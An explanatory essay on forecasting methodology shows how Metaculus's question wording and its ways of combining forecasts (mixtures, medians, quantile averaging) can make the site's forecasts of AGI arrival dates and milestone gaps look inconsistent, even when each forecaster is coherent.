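# How aggregation and differing forecaster groups make AGI forecasts look inconsistent

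## Linked AGI questions and what consistency requires of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. To estimate whether and when such a system will arrive, researchers survey experts, traders bet on prediction markets, and forecasting websites collect probabilities from volunteers. One of these websites, Metaculus, is often cited in discussions of AGI timelines. Its members forecast the answers to questions with written rules for settling them, and the site scores the members once the answers are known. For each question, it also publishes the Community Prediction, a median of members' forecasts that gives newer ones more weight. A single number or distribution that represents a group's forecasts is called an aggregate.

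Many of these aggregates concern the same future events, so they ought to be consistent with one another, but sometimes they are not. In October 2026, Metaculus showed a median date of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one, 38 months later. The same list included a question about how many months will pass between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and its median was 28.1 months. Superintelligence seems harder to achieve than general AI, so one would expect a number above 38. Readers of the site have puzzled over such mismatches for years. A group can produce contradictory aggregates even if each member's forecasts are perfectly consistent, so these mismatches don't necessarily mean that the forecasters are confused.

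### Four kinds of question

A date question asks when something will happen. The answer is a probability distribution over dates, and Metaculus displays its median, with an earlier and a later date in brackets. A yes/no question asks for the probability of an event, often by a fixed deadline. For example, one Metaculus question asks whether the group that develops the first AGI will belong to a for-profit corporation, and the forecast stood at 87% in October 2026.

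A gap question, such as the 28.1-month question, asks how long will pass between two milestones. A conditional question asks for a probability or a date, assuming some other event has occurred. "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", at 1%, is a conditional question. The 1% applies only if AGI has arrived, so it can't be used to infer how likely AGI is by 2030 or by 2100.

Metaculus also offers a more formal conditional, which its *FAQ* calls a Conditional Pair. It joins two existing yes/no questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves "yes" and another if the parent resolves "no". When the parent resolves, Metaculus cancels the branch that did not happen and scores only the other.

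### What the two main AGI questions require

Metaculus question 3479 is about weakly general AI, and question 5121 is about the first general AI system. Their resolution criteria, the conditions under which Metaculus will declare that the event has happened, do not set a lower and a higher threshold on one scale as neatly as the titles, which differ by one word, suggest.

Metaculus question 3479 opened in January 2020. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly", so older quotations of "the Metaculus AGI date" may refer to what is now the weak question. Question 5121 followed in August 2020. Manifold, a market site whose users trade in a play currency, has a copy of question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces its criteria in full. Each question lists four tests, and one system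 has to pass all four.

| Field | Weakly general AI (3479) | First general AI system (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
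| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, counting one answer per problem |
| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions |

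In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges are told to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest based on the Turing test, and nobody ever won its silver medal. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with common sense. The Hendrycks question set contains multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of academic subjects.

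Both questions also require a "unified" system, one that can explain its reasoning on one task or report its progress on another, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. Both can resolve on a credible statement from the developers, without a public demonstration. Question 5121 can also resolve by a majority vote of its author and two AI experts, while question 3479 uses such a vote only in a dispute.

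A system that satisfies number 5121 would very probably satisfy number 3479 too, but the wording does not guarantee it. Of the conditions in 3479, only the conversation test has a clear counterpart in 5121 that is at least as hard. A system trained on fifty SAT exams could meet every condition of 5121 and still break the SAT condition of 3479, which limits how many exams the training data may include. Nothing in 5121 measures how quickly a system learns, which is the purpose of the Atari test in 3479. A laboratory whose robot can build a model Ferrari may also not bother to run the Atari test or make any statement about it.

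How much these loopholes matter depends on which of the weak question's four tests is passed last. A LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it is the only one with an adversary. If that is right, question 5121 includes a harder version of the decisive test, and a system that could pass it should also pass the other three once somebody tries.

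It is possible to write the leftover doubt into the arithmetic. For any date *t*,

P(general AI by *t*) ≤ P(weak AI by *t*) + P(general AI by *t* but weak AI not yet).

If one milestone strictly implied the other, the last term would be zero, but here it is small and positive. A forecaster who assigns 2% probability to the loophole cases can consistently put the probability of general AI by some date up to two percentage points above that of weak AI. A ten-point excess would need another explanation.

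### Cumulative probability and the median date

The probabilities in that inequality are cumulative, meaning each is the probability that the event has happened by a given date. On Metaculus, a forecaster uses sliders to combine up to five bell-like components into a curve over a range of dates, and the site can display the result in cumulative form. The median date is when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone.

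| Period | Probability in the period | Cumulative probability at its end |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028–2029 | 15% | 25% |
| 2030–2032 | 25% | 50% |
| 2033–2039 | 20% | 70% |
| 2040–2059 | 15% | 85% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 15% | |

The median date is the end of 2032. The curve passes 25% at the end of 2029 and 75% sometime in the 2040s. These dates are the lower and upper quartiles, which Metaculus prints in brackets.

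The last row is easy to forget. Metaculus lets a question have an open upper bound, so that forecasters can place probability beyond the end of the range. With a closed bound, a forecaster who expects the event never to happen cannot express that. Both AGI questions have open upper bounds at about the year 2200. In July 2025, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027, with 1.5% of the probability beyond the upper bound. That 1.5% includes both the probability that the system arrives after the bound and the probability that it never arrives.

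The median depends on how much probability is in the last row and whether the question excludes that row. If the forecaster in the table put 55% on "2060 or later, or never" and shrank the other rows in proportion, the cumulative probability would reach only 45% by 2060, so there would be no median date within the range. If a survey instead asked the original forecaster for a median assuming the event happens before 2060, the answer would be the date when the cumulative probability reaches 42.5%, half of 85%. That date is early in 2032, most of a year before the ordinary median. Both medians are correct, but only the ordinary one includes the probability that the event happens in 2060 or later, or never.

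A distribution with some probability on "never" has no average date. If the last row of the table is counted as 2060, the average comes out at about 2038 or 2039, some six years after the median. Distributions for AGI usually have a long tail on the late side, which makes the average later but barely changes the median. Manifold has displayed an "expected" year of 2036.38 for its copy of the general-AI question. That figure could differ from a Metaculus median even if every participant on both sites held identical beliefs, so a gap between the two doesn't show that the forecasters disagree.

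In the October 2026 figures, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a date already past, although the question was still open. This need not be inconsistent, because the resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system that judges later accept. A forecaster may reasonably think that a qualifying system is already out but that nobody has checked it yet. Out-of-date forecasts could also produce this figure.

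### Four relations between linked forecasts

Forecasts are coherent when they agree with the rules of probability and with the logical relations between the events. Coherence is a weaker requirement than accuracy, since a coherent forecaster can still be wrong by thirty years. Four relations matter most for AGI questions.

The ordering constraint says that if milestone B implies milestone A, then B can be no more probable than A by any date. The cumulative curve for B must lie on or below the curve for A everywhere, and so every quantile of B, the median included, must fall no earlier than the matching quantile of A. The October 2026 aggregates on Metaculus pass at all three published points:

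| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 1 Nov 2029 |
| First general AI system | 26 Mar 2028 | 8 Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 |

The far tail looks consistent too. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 1.7% beyond its upper limit in February 2025, slightly more than the 1.5% for weak AI, although the two readings were taken five months apart. Medians in the right order don't guarantee consistency, because the two cumulative curves can still cross at 10% or 90%.

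Probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility must sum to 100%. The table of periods above meets this requirement by construction, but on separate yes/no questions readers have to check it themselves. Metaculus gave an 87% probability that the first AGI would come from a for-profit corporation and 11% that it would come from a government project. If the two are mutually exclusive, that leaves 2% for universities, charities and everything else, which is low but possible. On Metaculus's multiple-choice questions, each forecaster's options have to add up to 100%. According to the Metaculus FAQ, the published numbers for several yes/no questions grouped on one page need not, because the site combines the forecasts on each question independently.

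The third relation concerns conditional forecasts. The probability that two events both happen equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Someone who gives 25% to AGI before 2030, and 40% to a government takeover of the developer if that happens, must therefore give 10% to both happening. A Conditional Pair, which forecasts a child event both with and without its parent event, also allows a check on the child's overall probability. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to rain today (the parent), and gives rain tomorrow (the child) a 60% chance if it rains today and 30% if it does not. To be consistent, their overall forecast for rain tomorrow at that moment must be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%.

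Last, a forecaster's answers to a date question and a yes/no question about the same event must agree. The forecaster in the table gives 25% to the milestone by the end of 2029, so the same forecaster's answer to "Will it happen before 2030?" must be 25%. Yes/no questions with successive deadlines give points on a cumulative curve, so their probabilities can never fall as the deadline moves later. However, when a date question specifies only a period rather than an exact day, Metaculus by default resolves it at the period's midpoint, and a yes/no question with a deadline inside that period may resolve differently.

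In every possible future, the gap between weak and general AI is the later date minus the earlier one. A single forecaster's gap forecast therefore depends on which dates for weak AI they pair with which dates for general AI, and their separate probability curves for the two dates do not contain that information. Two people with identical curves for both dates can hold different views of the gap and both be coherent.

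### Three ways to get a contradiction

When published numbers break one of these relations, the reason may be a genuine inconsistency, where one person's own forecasts break it. This happens easily, for example when a member updates a forecast on weak AI after a new model comes out but forgets to update the matching one on general AI.

A contradiction can also be an aggregation artifact. In that case, every forecaster is consistent, and the conflict comes from how the site combines forecasts, the weight it gives to newer ones, or different people answering each question.

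The remaining possibility is that the questions are about different things. Titles are a poor guide to this, as the renaming of question 3479 shows. Careful readers can also interpret a single question's criteria differently, and Metaculus sometimes annuls questions for this reason. Forecasts about different events need not agree, so differences in definition have to be ruled out before anyone looks for an artifact. A practical test is to look for a concrete case in which one question resolves and the other does not. Such cases exist for the two main AGI questions but are far-fetched, so it is still fair to expect their forecasts to be ordered, give or take a few points.

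Forecasts on linked questions also need to be compared as of the same date. In June 2026 Metaculus showed medians of 23 June 2028 for weak AI and February 2033 for general AI, about 56 months apart. By October both dates had moved earlier and the gap had shrunk to 38 months. Subtracting the June date for weak AI from the October date for general AI gives about 28 months, which matches the forecast on the gap question almost exactly, but only by coincidence.

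The gap question also has a definitional problem, because it covers the time from weak AGI to "superintelligent AI", a term that does not appear in question 5121. Unless the endpoints of the two questions turn out to mean the same thing, 28.1 months and 38 months are estimates of different intervals.

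## Averaged distributions and median probabilities

Suppose three people forecast whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. Ana gives it 90%, while Ben and Carla each give it 40%. The average of their probabilities is 57% and the median is 40%. If a site uses the average for one question and the median for another, the two results will conflict on whether AGI will probably arrive by then.

### The mixture and the median

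The average is the usual way to combine whole distributions. At each date, the site takes the forecasters' cumulative probabilities and averages them, giving some people more weight than others if it wishes. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the probability that person *i* gives to the event happening by date *t*, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1, then the combined curve is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t).

Statisticians call this a mixture or a linear pool. It is the forecast of someone who picks a group member at random, each with probability equal to that member's weight, and adopts that member's view.

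The median rule instead takes the middle probability at each date. With three forecasters, this is the second-highest. If the weights are unequal, it is the probability with half the total weight on either side.

Here are complete forecasts for the three people, all of them invented. The figures are cumulative probabilities.

| By the end of | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mixture | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
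| 2027 | 30% | 8% | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| 2028 | 60% | 18% | 15% | 31% | 18% |
| 2029 | 80% | 29% | 27% | 45% | 29% |
| 2030 | 90% | 40% | 40% | 57% | 40% |
| 2031 | 93% | 46% | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| 2032 | 95% | 50% | 58% | 68% | 58% |

If probability accrues evenly within each year, the mixture passes 50% in late May 2030. The median column doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2031, 19 months later. Suppose a site asks these three people "When will AGI arrive?" and combines their answers with a mixture. It also asks them "Will AGI arrive before 2031?" and publishes the median. The date page will show a median in May 2030, and the yes/no page will show a probability of 40%. Ana, Ben and Carla each gave the same probability of AGI before 2031 on both pages, so all three are coherent.

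The two rules differ most when the forecasts are lopsided. Ben and Carla put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 8% and 5%. Someone who disagrees with them can be 22 points higher, as Ana is, but not 22 points lower, because a probability can't be negative. The mixture is therefore usually above the median when most people think an event is unlikely, and below it when most think it likely. If three people gave 95%, 93% and 50% for AGI by 2100, the median would be 93% and the mixture 79%. As a result, a mixture curve tends to start rising earlier and level off later than the median curve.

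In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 1.5% chance that weakly general AI would arrive after about 2200 or never. That figure could come from a group in which everyone gives 1.5%. If the site uses a mixture, it could also come from a group in which one person in twenty gives 30% and everyone else gives 0%. Taking the median probability instead would give 0% for the second group.

There is a limit to how far the mixture's probability can be from the median probability. If the median in a large group is 40%, the mixture's probability is lowest, at 20%, when the lower half all give 0% and the upper half all give 40%. It is highest, at 70%, when the lower half all give 40% and the upper half all give 100%. For the mixture's median date to fall before the deadline, the upper half has to average at least 60%. If the median probability were 10%, the upper half would have to average at least 90%, which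 is possible only in a group split into two camps.

### Why two medians agree

If the site used medians on both pages, the contradiction would disappear. Ana's median date is the end of August 2028, Carla's is the end of 2031 and Ben's is the end of 2032. The median of these dates is the end of 2031, which is also when the median column in the table reaches 50%. The two dates match for any odd number of equally weighted people with continuous distributions.

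Let there be 2*k* + 1 people, and let *mᵢ* be person *i*'s median date, the first date at which *Fᵢ* reaches 50%.

1. Cumulative probabilities never fall, so *Fᵢ(t)* is at least 50% exactly when *mᵢ* is no later than *t*.
2. The median probability at *t* is at least 50% exactly when *k* + 1 or more people have *Fᵢ(t)* of at least 50%.
3. By step 1, those are the people whose median dates are no later than *t*. There are *k* + 1 or more of them exactly when the median of the median dates is no later than *t*.

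The median probability reaches 50% at the median of the forecasters' median dates. The same argument works for other percentages. For example, the median probability reaches 25% at the median of their lower-quartile dates. This works because a median depends only on the order of the values, and a forecaster whose curve reaches 50% before a given date also puts more than 50% on the event happening by that date.

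With an even number of people, the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle values, which brings an average back into the calculation. For Ana and Ben alone, the midpoint of their median dates is the end of October 2030, but the average of their probabilities reaches 50% in mid-September 2029. In a group of several hundred, the two middle forecasts will usually be close together, so this hardly matters. Unequal weights don't cause a mismatch either, provided each person has the same weight on both questions and no group of people holds exactly half the total.

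The combining rule alone can therefore create a contradiction only if at least one of the two forecasts is an average. If both use the same average, they agree. For example, if the site published the mean probability of 57% on the yes/no page, it would match the mixture on the date page, whose value for the end of 2030 is that same mean.

### The rules on Metaculus

For yes/no questions, Metaculus takes a median. In an example from its FAQ, two forecasters give 80% and 60%, and a third joins a day later with 20%. The Community Prediction is 70% on the first day and 60% on the second, whereas the average of the three forecasts is 53%. The example leaves out the extra weight that Metaculus gives to newer forecasts. An Effective Altruism Forum post about yes/no questions, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, also describes the Community Prediction as "a recency-weighted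 median of all forecasts".

The rule for date questions is less clear. Metaculus describes the Community Prediction in general as "based on the median of user forecasts weighted by recency", without giving a separate rule for date questions. In an analysis of its AI record that included date and number questions, Metaculus called the Community Prediction a "time-weighted median". Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* uses the vaguer phrase "robust time-weighted aggregation". According to older descriptions of the site, however, it averages the forecasters' distributions on date questions, which produces a mixture.

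Some of the confusion comes from the word "median", which can refer to the middle forecaster or to the middle of a distribution. On a date question, the headline figure is the middle of a distribution, however the site combined the forecasts. *Metaculus and medians*, a blog post about a question on numbers of deaths, argues that the site's Community Prediction, "the median outcome of the aggregate position", was four to seven times too low for the purpose at hand. On questions about a date or a number, Metaculus charts show the community's whole combined distribution beside the forecaster's own. In one FAQ example, the community gives a 69.4% probability that the answer falls below a certain value, while the forecaster gives 50.47%.

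Either averaging or taking the median could produce a curve like that. According to its documentation, Metaculus's programming interface takes a numeric forecast as a list of about 200 cumulative probabilities, running from the bottom of the range to the top. Taking the average or the median of the forecasts at each position in the list produces a valid cumulative curve, because averages and medians of rising curves also rise.

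The best clue in the current FAQ is its description of question groups, which are sets of related questions on one page. Metaculus writes there that the Community Prediction displays "a median or a weighted aggregate of the forecasts on each subquestion, respectively". The word "respectively" makes sense only if some types of question get a median and others get something else. Together with the older descriptions, this makes the mixture the more likely rule for dates, though the FAQ's general wording still suggests otherwise. Metaculus publishes its website's source code, so anyone who needs to be certain about a particular month can look up the version that was running then.

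If date questions use a mixture, a Metaculus median date can legitimately fall before a deadline that has less than a 50% probability on the yes/no page. If they use a median with the same weights, the proof above applies, and any mismatch between the two pages must have another cause.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging dates

A mixture averages forecasters' probabilities at a fixed date. Quantile averaging instead fixes a probability and averages the dates, or quantiles, at which the forecasters' cumulative curves reach it. With this method, the site would average everyone's median dates to get the combined median, and their lower quartiles to get the combined lower quartile. On a chart of the curves, this averages horizontally, while a mixture averages vertically.

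Three reasonable ways of combining Ana, Ben and Carla's forecasts give different dates. The average of their median dates is about 21 March 2031. The mixture's median is ten months earlier, in May 2030, and the median of their median dates is nine months later, in December 2031.

Working vertically or horizontally gives the same result with medians, as the proof shows, but can give very different results with averages. For example, one person might be sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, and another that it will arrive in 2048 or 2049, each spreading their probability evenly over the two years. Averaging their probabilities gives a mixture with half its probability in each period and none in the eighteen years between. Its cumulative curve stays at 50% from the start of 2030 to the start of 2048, so any date in that stretch is a median. Averaging their quantiles gives a forecast of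 2038 or 2039, which both people consider impossible.

Both methods give an average date of the start of 2039, but the standard deviation is about ten years for the mixture and seven months for the quantile average.

Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that the two methods always give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the smaller variance. They then compared the methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists in the United States. Averaging quantiles was more accurate, whether the probability average was too confident or not confident enough.

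The quantile average can beat the mixture even when the mixture is already too narrow, which is surprising because the quantile average is narrower still. The paper's explanation is that the two methods produce distributions of different shapes, and the shape of the quantile average can make up for its narrowness.

Later work hasn't found a method that is best in general. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, Evan Ray and colleagues (2023) recommended combining research teams' forecasts by taking an equally weighted median of their quantiles, largely because some teams' forecasts were occasionally badly wrong. By the argument above, this is also the median of the teams' cumulative probabilities, at least when the number of teams is odd.

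Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argued that the choice between quantile averaging and a mixture should depend on why the forecasts differ. If all the forecasters are estimating the same distribution and differ through something like sampling error, quantile averaging removes that error and keeps the width of a typical forecast. If they differ because nobody knows which account of the world is right, their differences are part of the uncertainty, and a mixture preserves them.

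AGI forecasts seem closer to the second case. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2049 probably disagree about whether current methods will scale, and there is no reason to think the truth lies in the middle. The growth and inflation results may not carry over, because they come from economists who share most of their data and learn the outcome every year. No one has been able to score the methods on AGI dates, since AGI hasn't happened yet.

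Quantile averaging has two more problems with AGI forecasts. The first is that forecasters may put some probability on AGI never arriving. If Ben puts 20% on never, his cumulative probability stays at or below 80%, so he has no 90% date to average. A mixture averages his 80% with the others' probabilities, and a median treats his missing date as later than all the rest.

The second is sensitivity to extreme forecasts. Suppose Ben becomes a sceptic, moves his median date from the end of 2032 to the end of 2132, and puts almost nothing on the years before 2033. The average of the three median dates moves 33 years later. The mixture's median moves from May 2030 to about September 2032, and the median of the median dates doesn't move, because Ben was already the latest of the three. In a group of a hundred equally weighted people, one person can change a mixture's cumulative probability by at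 most one percentage point at any date. Metaculus describes its Community Prediction as fairly insensitive to outliers, but that is true of both the median and the mixture, so the description doesn't show which one the site uses.

For yes/no questions, forecasts can be combined by taking the mean or the median of the probabilities. The two have been nearly equally accurate on resolved Metaculus questions, so accuracy is a weak reason to prefer either. The mean has the advantage of being consistent with how date questions are aggregated, while the median is less affected by outliers.

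### Medians that don't add up to 100%

Medians cause a different problem when a site asks about several mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose three people forecast which type of organisation will build the first AGI.

| | Company | Government | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second person | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Third person | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
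| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Each person's probabilities add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 90%, even though there is no fourth outcome. Medians can also add up to more than 100%. If the three people gave (45, 45, 10), (45, 10, 45) and (10, 45, 45), every median would be 45% and the total would be 135%. Averages always add up to 100% because averaging the probabilities and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first. This isn't generally true of medians. The problem arises only with three or more outcomes. With two, such as "yes" and "no", the medians add up to 100% because the person in the middle for "yes" is also in the middle for "no".

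This is why the published numbers in a Metaculus question group can fail to sum to 100%, and the same can happen with separate yes/no questions about mutually exclusive outcomes. The Community Predictions for a for-profit corporation and a government project building the first AGI add up to 98%, but the median forecast for a university or a charity, if Metaculus asked for it, could easily be 4% rather than the remaining 2%.

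Periods of time are exclusive outcomes too. In the first table of this section, Ana's probabilities are 30% for the period up to the end of 2027, then 30%, 20%, 10%, 3% and 2% for the years 2028 to 2032. If a site asked a separate yes/no question for each of these six periods, the three forecasters' medians would be 8%, 10%, 12%, 11%, 6% and 4%. These add up to 51%, but the median probability of AGI by the end of 2032 is 58%. For the probability of AGI by a certain date, a question with that deadline is better than a sum of medians for shorter periods.

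Metaculus says the probabilities on a multiple-choice question, such as "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?", sum to 100%. Medians taken separately for each option may not. The site must therefore average the forecasts for each option or, if it uses medians as its general description suggests, rescale them. Rescaling would turn the medians of 30, 30 and 30 in the table above into about 33 each.

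Rescaling corrects the total but can create another mismatch. In the example with the 135% total, rescaling lowers each option from 45% to 33%. If the site also asked a yes/no question about one of these outcomes, the same three people, with the same beliefs, would produce a Community Prediction of 45% there and 33% on the multiple-choice page. A gap between the two formats is therefore not a sign that anyone has changed their mind.

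### Both rules preserve order

Aggregation preserves the ordering constraint much better. Suppose milestone B implies milestone A, as general AI nearly implies weakly general AI. A coherent forecaster never gives B a higher probability than A at any date. If the same people answer both questions and each has the same weight on both, the aggregates must follow the same order.

For the mixture, let *Aᵢ(t)* and *Bᵢ(t)* be the probabilities that person *i* gives to A and B happening by date *t*, and let *wᵢ* be that person's weight. Since *Bᵢ(t)* ≤ *Aᵢ(t)* for everybody and weights are never negative, *wᵢBᵢ(t)* ≤ *wᵢAᵢ(t)*. Summing over everybody shows that the mixture's probability of B by date *t* is no higher than its probability of A.

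If A's median probability is *M*, the people who gave A a probability of *M* or less hold at least half the total weight. Each of them gave B no higher a probability than A, so at least half the weight on B is also at or below *M*, and B's median can't be higher than *M*. The result still holds if an equally weighted group has an even number of people and the site averages the two middle values, because each of B's middle values is no higher than the corresponding one of A's.

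Since this is true at every date, B's aggregate curve never rises above A's, and its median and other quartiles can't come earlier than A's. The loopholes in the Metaculus criteria weaken this result only slightly. If they lead each forecaster to give general AI a probability at most two percentage points higher than weak AI, the aggregate for general AI can exceed the one for weak AI by at most two points under either rule.

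All of this assumes that the site applies the same rule to both questions. That holds for the two main AGI questions on Metaculus, which are both date questions, but it may not hold when a date question is compared with a yes/no question. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla give weak AI a 90%, 40% and 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and each gives general AI five points less (85%, 35% and 35%). A yes/no question on weak AI would show the median, 40%. A date question on general AI that used a mixture would show 52% by the same date. The harder milestone would look 12 points more likely than the easier one, even though all three forecasters thought it less likely.

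A correctly ordered median or average also doesn't guarantee that each forecaster's probabilities are in the correct order. Suppose three people give weak AI 50%, 40% and 30%, and general AI 45%, 25% and 35%. Both the median and the average are 40% for weak AI and 35% for general AI, which is the correct order. But the third person gave general AI a higher probability than weak AI, and readers can't tell this from the published figures.

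## Gaps and conditional forecasts: why aggregates cannot be subtracted or multiplied

Even when the median dates for weak and general AI are in the right order, subtracting one from the other can give a misleading gap. Suppose Dev, Elsa and Femi each predict a specific date for each milestone.

| | Weak AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years |
| Elsa | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
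| Femi | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Median | 2028 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Mean | 2030 | 2035.3 | 5.3 years |

The median dates are eight years apart, but the median gap is three years. Elsa has the middle date for weak AI, Femi has the middle date for general AI, and Dev has the middle gap. Subtracting the medians means subtracting Elsa's weak AI date from Femi's general AI date, and nobody in the group expects that pair of dates.

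### When medians can be subtracted

A single forecaster can produce the same numbers by giving a probability of one third to each row of the table. The forecaster might think that current methods could reach both milestones within a few years, that weak AI could come soon but progress could then stall, and that weak AI could take until 2035, when little else would be needed to reach the second milestone. This forecaster would correctly report median dates of 2028 and 2036 and a median gap of three years.

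Averaging the distributions of Dev, Elsa and Femi gives exactly this forecaster's distribution, and taking medians gives the same three headline numbers. The subtraction therefore fails under both the mixture and median rules.

Even knowing the full distributions of both dates isn't enough to determine the median gap. If weak AI is equally likely in 2027, 2028 and 2035, and general AI in 2030, 2036 and 2040, there are four ways to pair the dates so that weak AI always comes first. The median gap is five years in two of the pairings, three years in another and two years in the last. None of these equals the eight years between the median dates, 2028 and 2036.

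Subtracting medians can also understate the gap. Suppose one person expects the two milestones in 2027 and 2037, another in 2035 and 2036, and a third in 2036 and 2046. The median dates, 2035 and 2037, are only two years apart, but the median gap is ten years. Metaculus's gap forecast could therefore be longer or shorter than the difference between its two median dates.

Subtracting the medians gives the exact median gap if forecasters with later dates for weak AI never have shorter gaps. The person with the middle date for weak AI then also has the middle gap and the middle date for general AI. If the dates for weak AI in the table were paired with gaps of 1, 3 and 12 years, in that order, the dates for general AI would be 2028, 2031 and 2047. The median date for general AI would be three years after the median for weak AI, which equals the median gap.

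It is hard to say whether AGI forecasts meet this condition. A late date for weak AI might mean AI research is slow in general, which would suggest a long gap. It might also mean computers and robots will have had more time to improve, which would suggest a short one. The subtraction also works if both dates and the gap have symmetric distributions, because the medians then equal the means. This is of little help because most AGI forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

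### Why averages don't solve the problem

Means can be subtracted as long as they exist. In the table, the mean dates are 5.3 years apart, and the mean gap is 5.3 years in all four pairings of the dates, because the gaps always add up to the total of the later dates minus the total of the earlier ones.

Mean dates can't simply be subtracted if general AI may never arrive. If we add a fourth scenario, in which weak AI arrives in 2050 and general AI never does, and give each scenario a probability of 25%, the mean date for weak AI becomes 2035, but general AI has no mean date. Averaging its date over only the scenarios in which it arrives gives 2035.3, four months after the mean for weak AI, but the mean gap in those scenarios is still 5.3 years. The fourth scenario counts towards one mean date and not the other, so subtracting them doesn't give the mean gap.

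A site could avoid this by counting "never" as some distant year. The mean gap in the four scenarios is 41.5 years if that year is 2200 and 16.5 years if it is 2100. Subtraction works again, but the result depends mostly on an arbitrary cut-off. Medians usually avoid this problem, but readers can't subtract them to find the gap.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

The gap example has a yes/no version. Here are the answers that Dev, Elsa and Femi would give to three questions.

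| | Weak AI by the end of 2030? | General AI within four years of weak AI? | General AI by the end of 2034? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elsa | Yes | No | No |
| Femi | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If weak AI arrives by the end of 2030 and general AI follows within four years, general AI must arrive by the end of 2034. Each premise has majority support, but most people reject the conclusion, even though each person's answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars noticed it in courts with several judges, where most judges can accept each element of a claim while most reject the claim itself.

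Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting procedures have the same problem. Their theorem is about yes/no judgments on linked propositions, such as "A", "B" and "A and B". It covers procedures that accept any consistent set of individual judgments, count everyone equally, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. No such procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

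The dilemma also affects median probabilities, because the median is the majority vote when everyone answers 0% or 100%. Less extreme forecasts can cause it too. Suppose Dev, Elsa and Femi give probabilities for the three questions.

| | Weak AI by the end of 2030 | General AI within four years of weak AI | General AI by the end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Elsa | 75% | 25% | 20% |
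| Femi | 25% | 75% | 20% |
| Median | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 38% |

If two events each have a probability of 75%, the probability that both happen is at least 50%. General AI by the end of 2034 should therefore have a probability of at least 50%, but its median forecast is 20%, so no one could coherently hold all three median forecasts. The average forecasts are coherent, because the probability that two events at 60% both happen can be as low as 20%.

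### Why question-by-question pooling has to be an average

It is no accident that the averages pass. Kevin McConway (1981) and Carl Wagner (1982), building on work by Wagner and János Aczél, showed that linear pooling, with its weighted averages, is essentially the only rule that can do this one event at a time. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give a version of the theorem with these assumptions:

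- There are at least three possible outcomes, and the forecasts cover every combination of them.
- The rule accepts any coherent forecasts and always returns a coherent result.
- The group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. This is called eventwise independence.
- If all members have identical forecasts, the group's forecast is the same as theirs.

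The only rules that satisfy all of these are weighted averages, with the same weights for every event.

Suppose the first AGI will come from a company, a government or some other body. Dev gives 50% to a company and 20% to a government, while Elsa gives 30% and 40%, so both give 70% to "a company or a government". If a rule for combining forecasts treats all events alike and its probabilities must add up, its result for (70%, 70%) must equal its result for (50%, 30%) plus its result for (20%, 40%). The same must hold for every other way of splitting the probabilities. Among rules whose results stay between 0% and 100%, only weighted sums of the individual probabilities, with fixed weights, meet this requirement. The weights must add up to 1, because the group has to give 100% when everyone does.

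Under the theorem, a platform that handles each question separately must either publish weighted averages with fixed weights or accept that some sets of its published numbers will contradict one another. The median is not a weighted average with fixed weights, so a site that uses it will sometimes publish contradictory numbers. Rescaling a set of medians to add up to 100% gives up eventwise independence instead, since each option's number then depends on the forecasts for the others.

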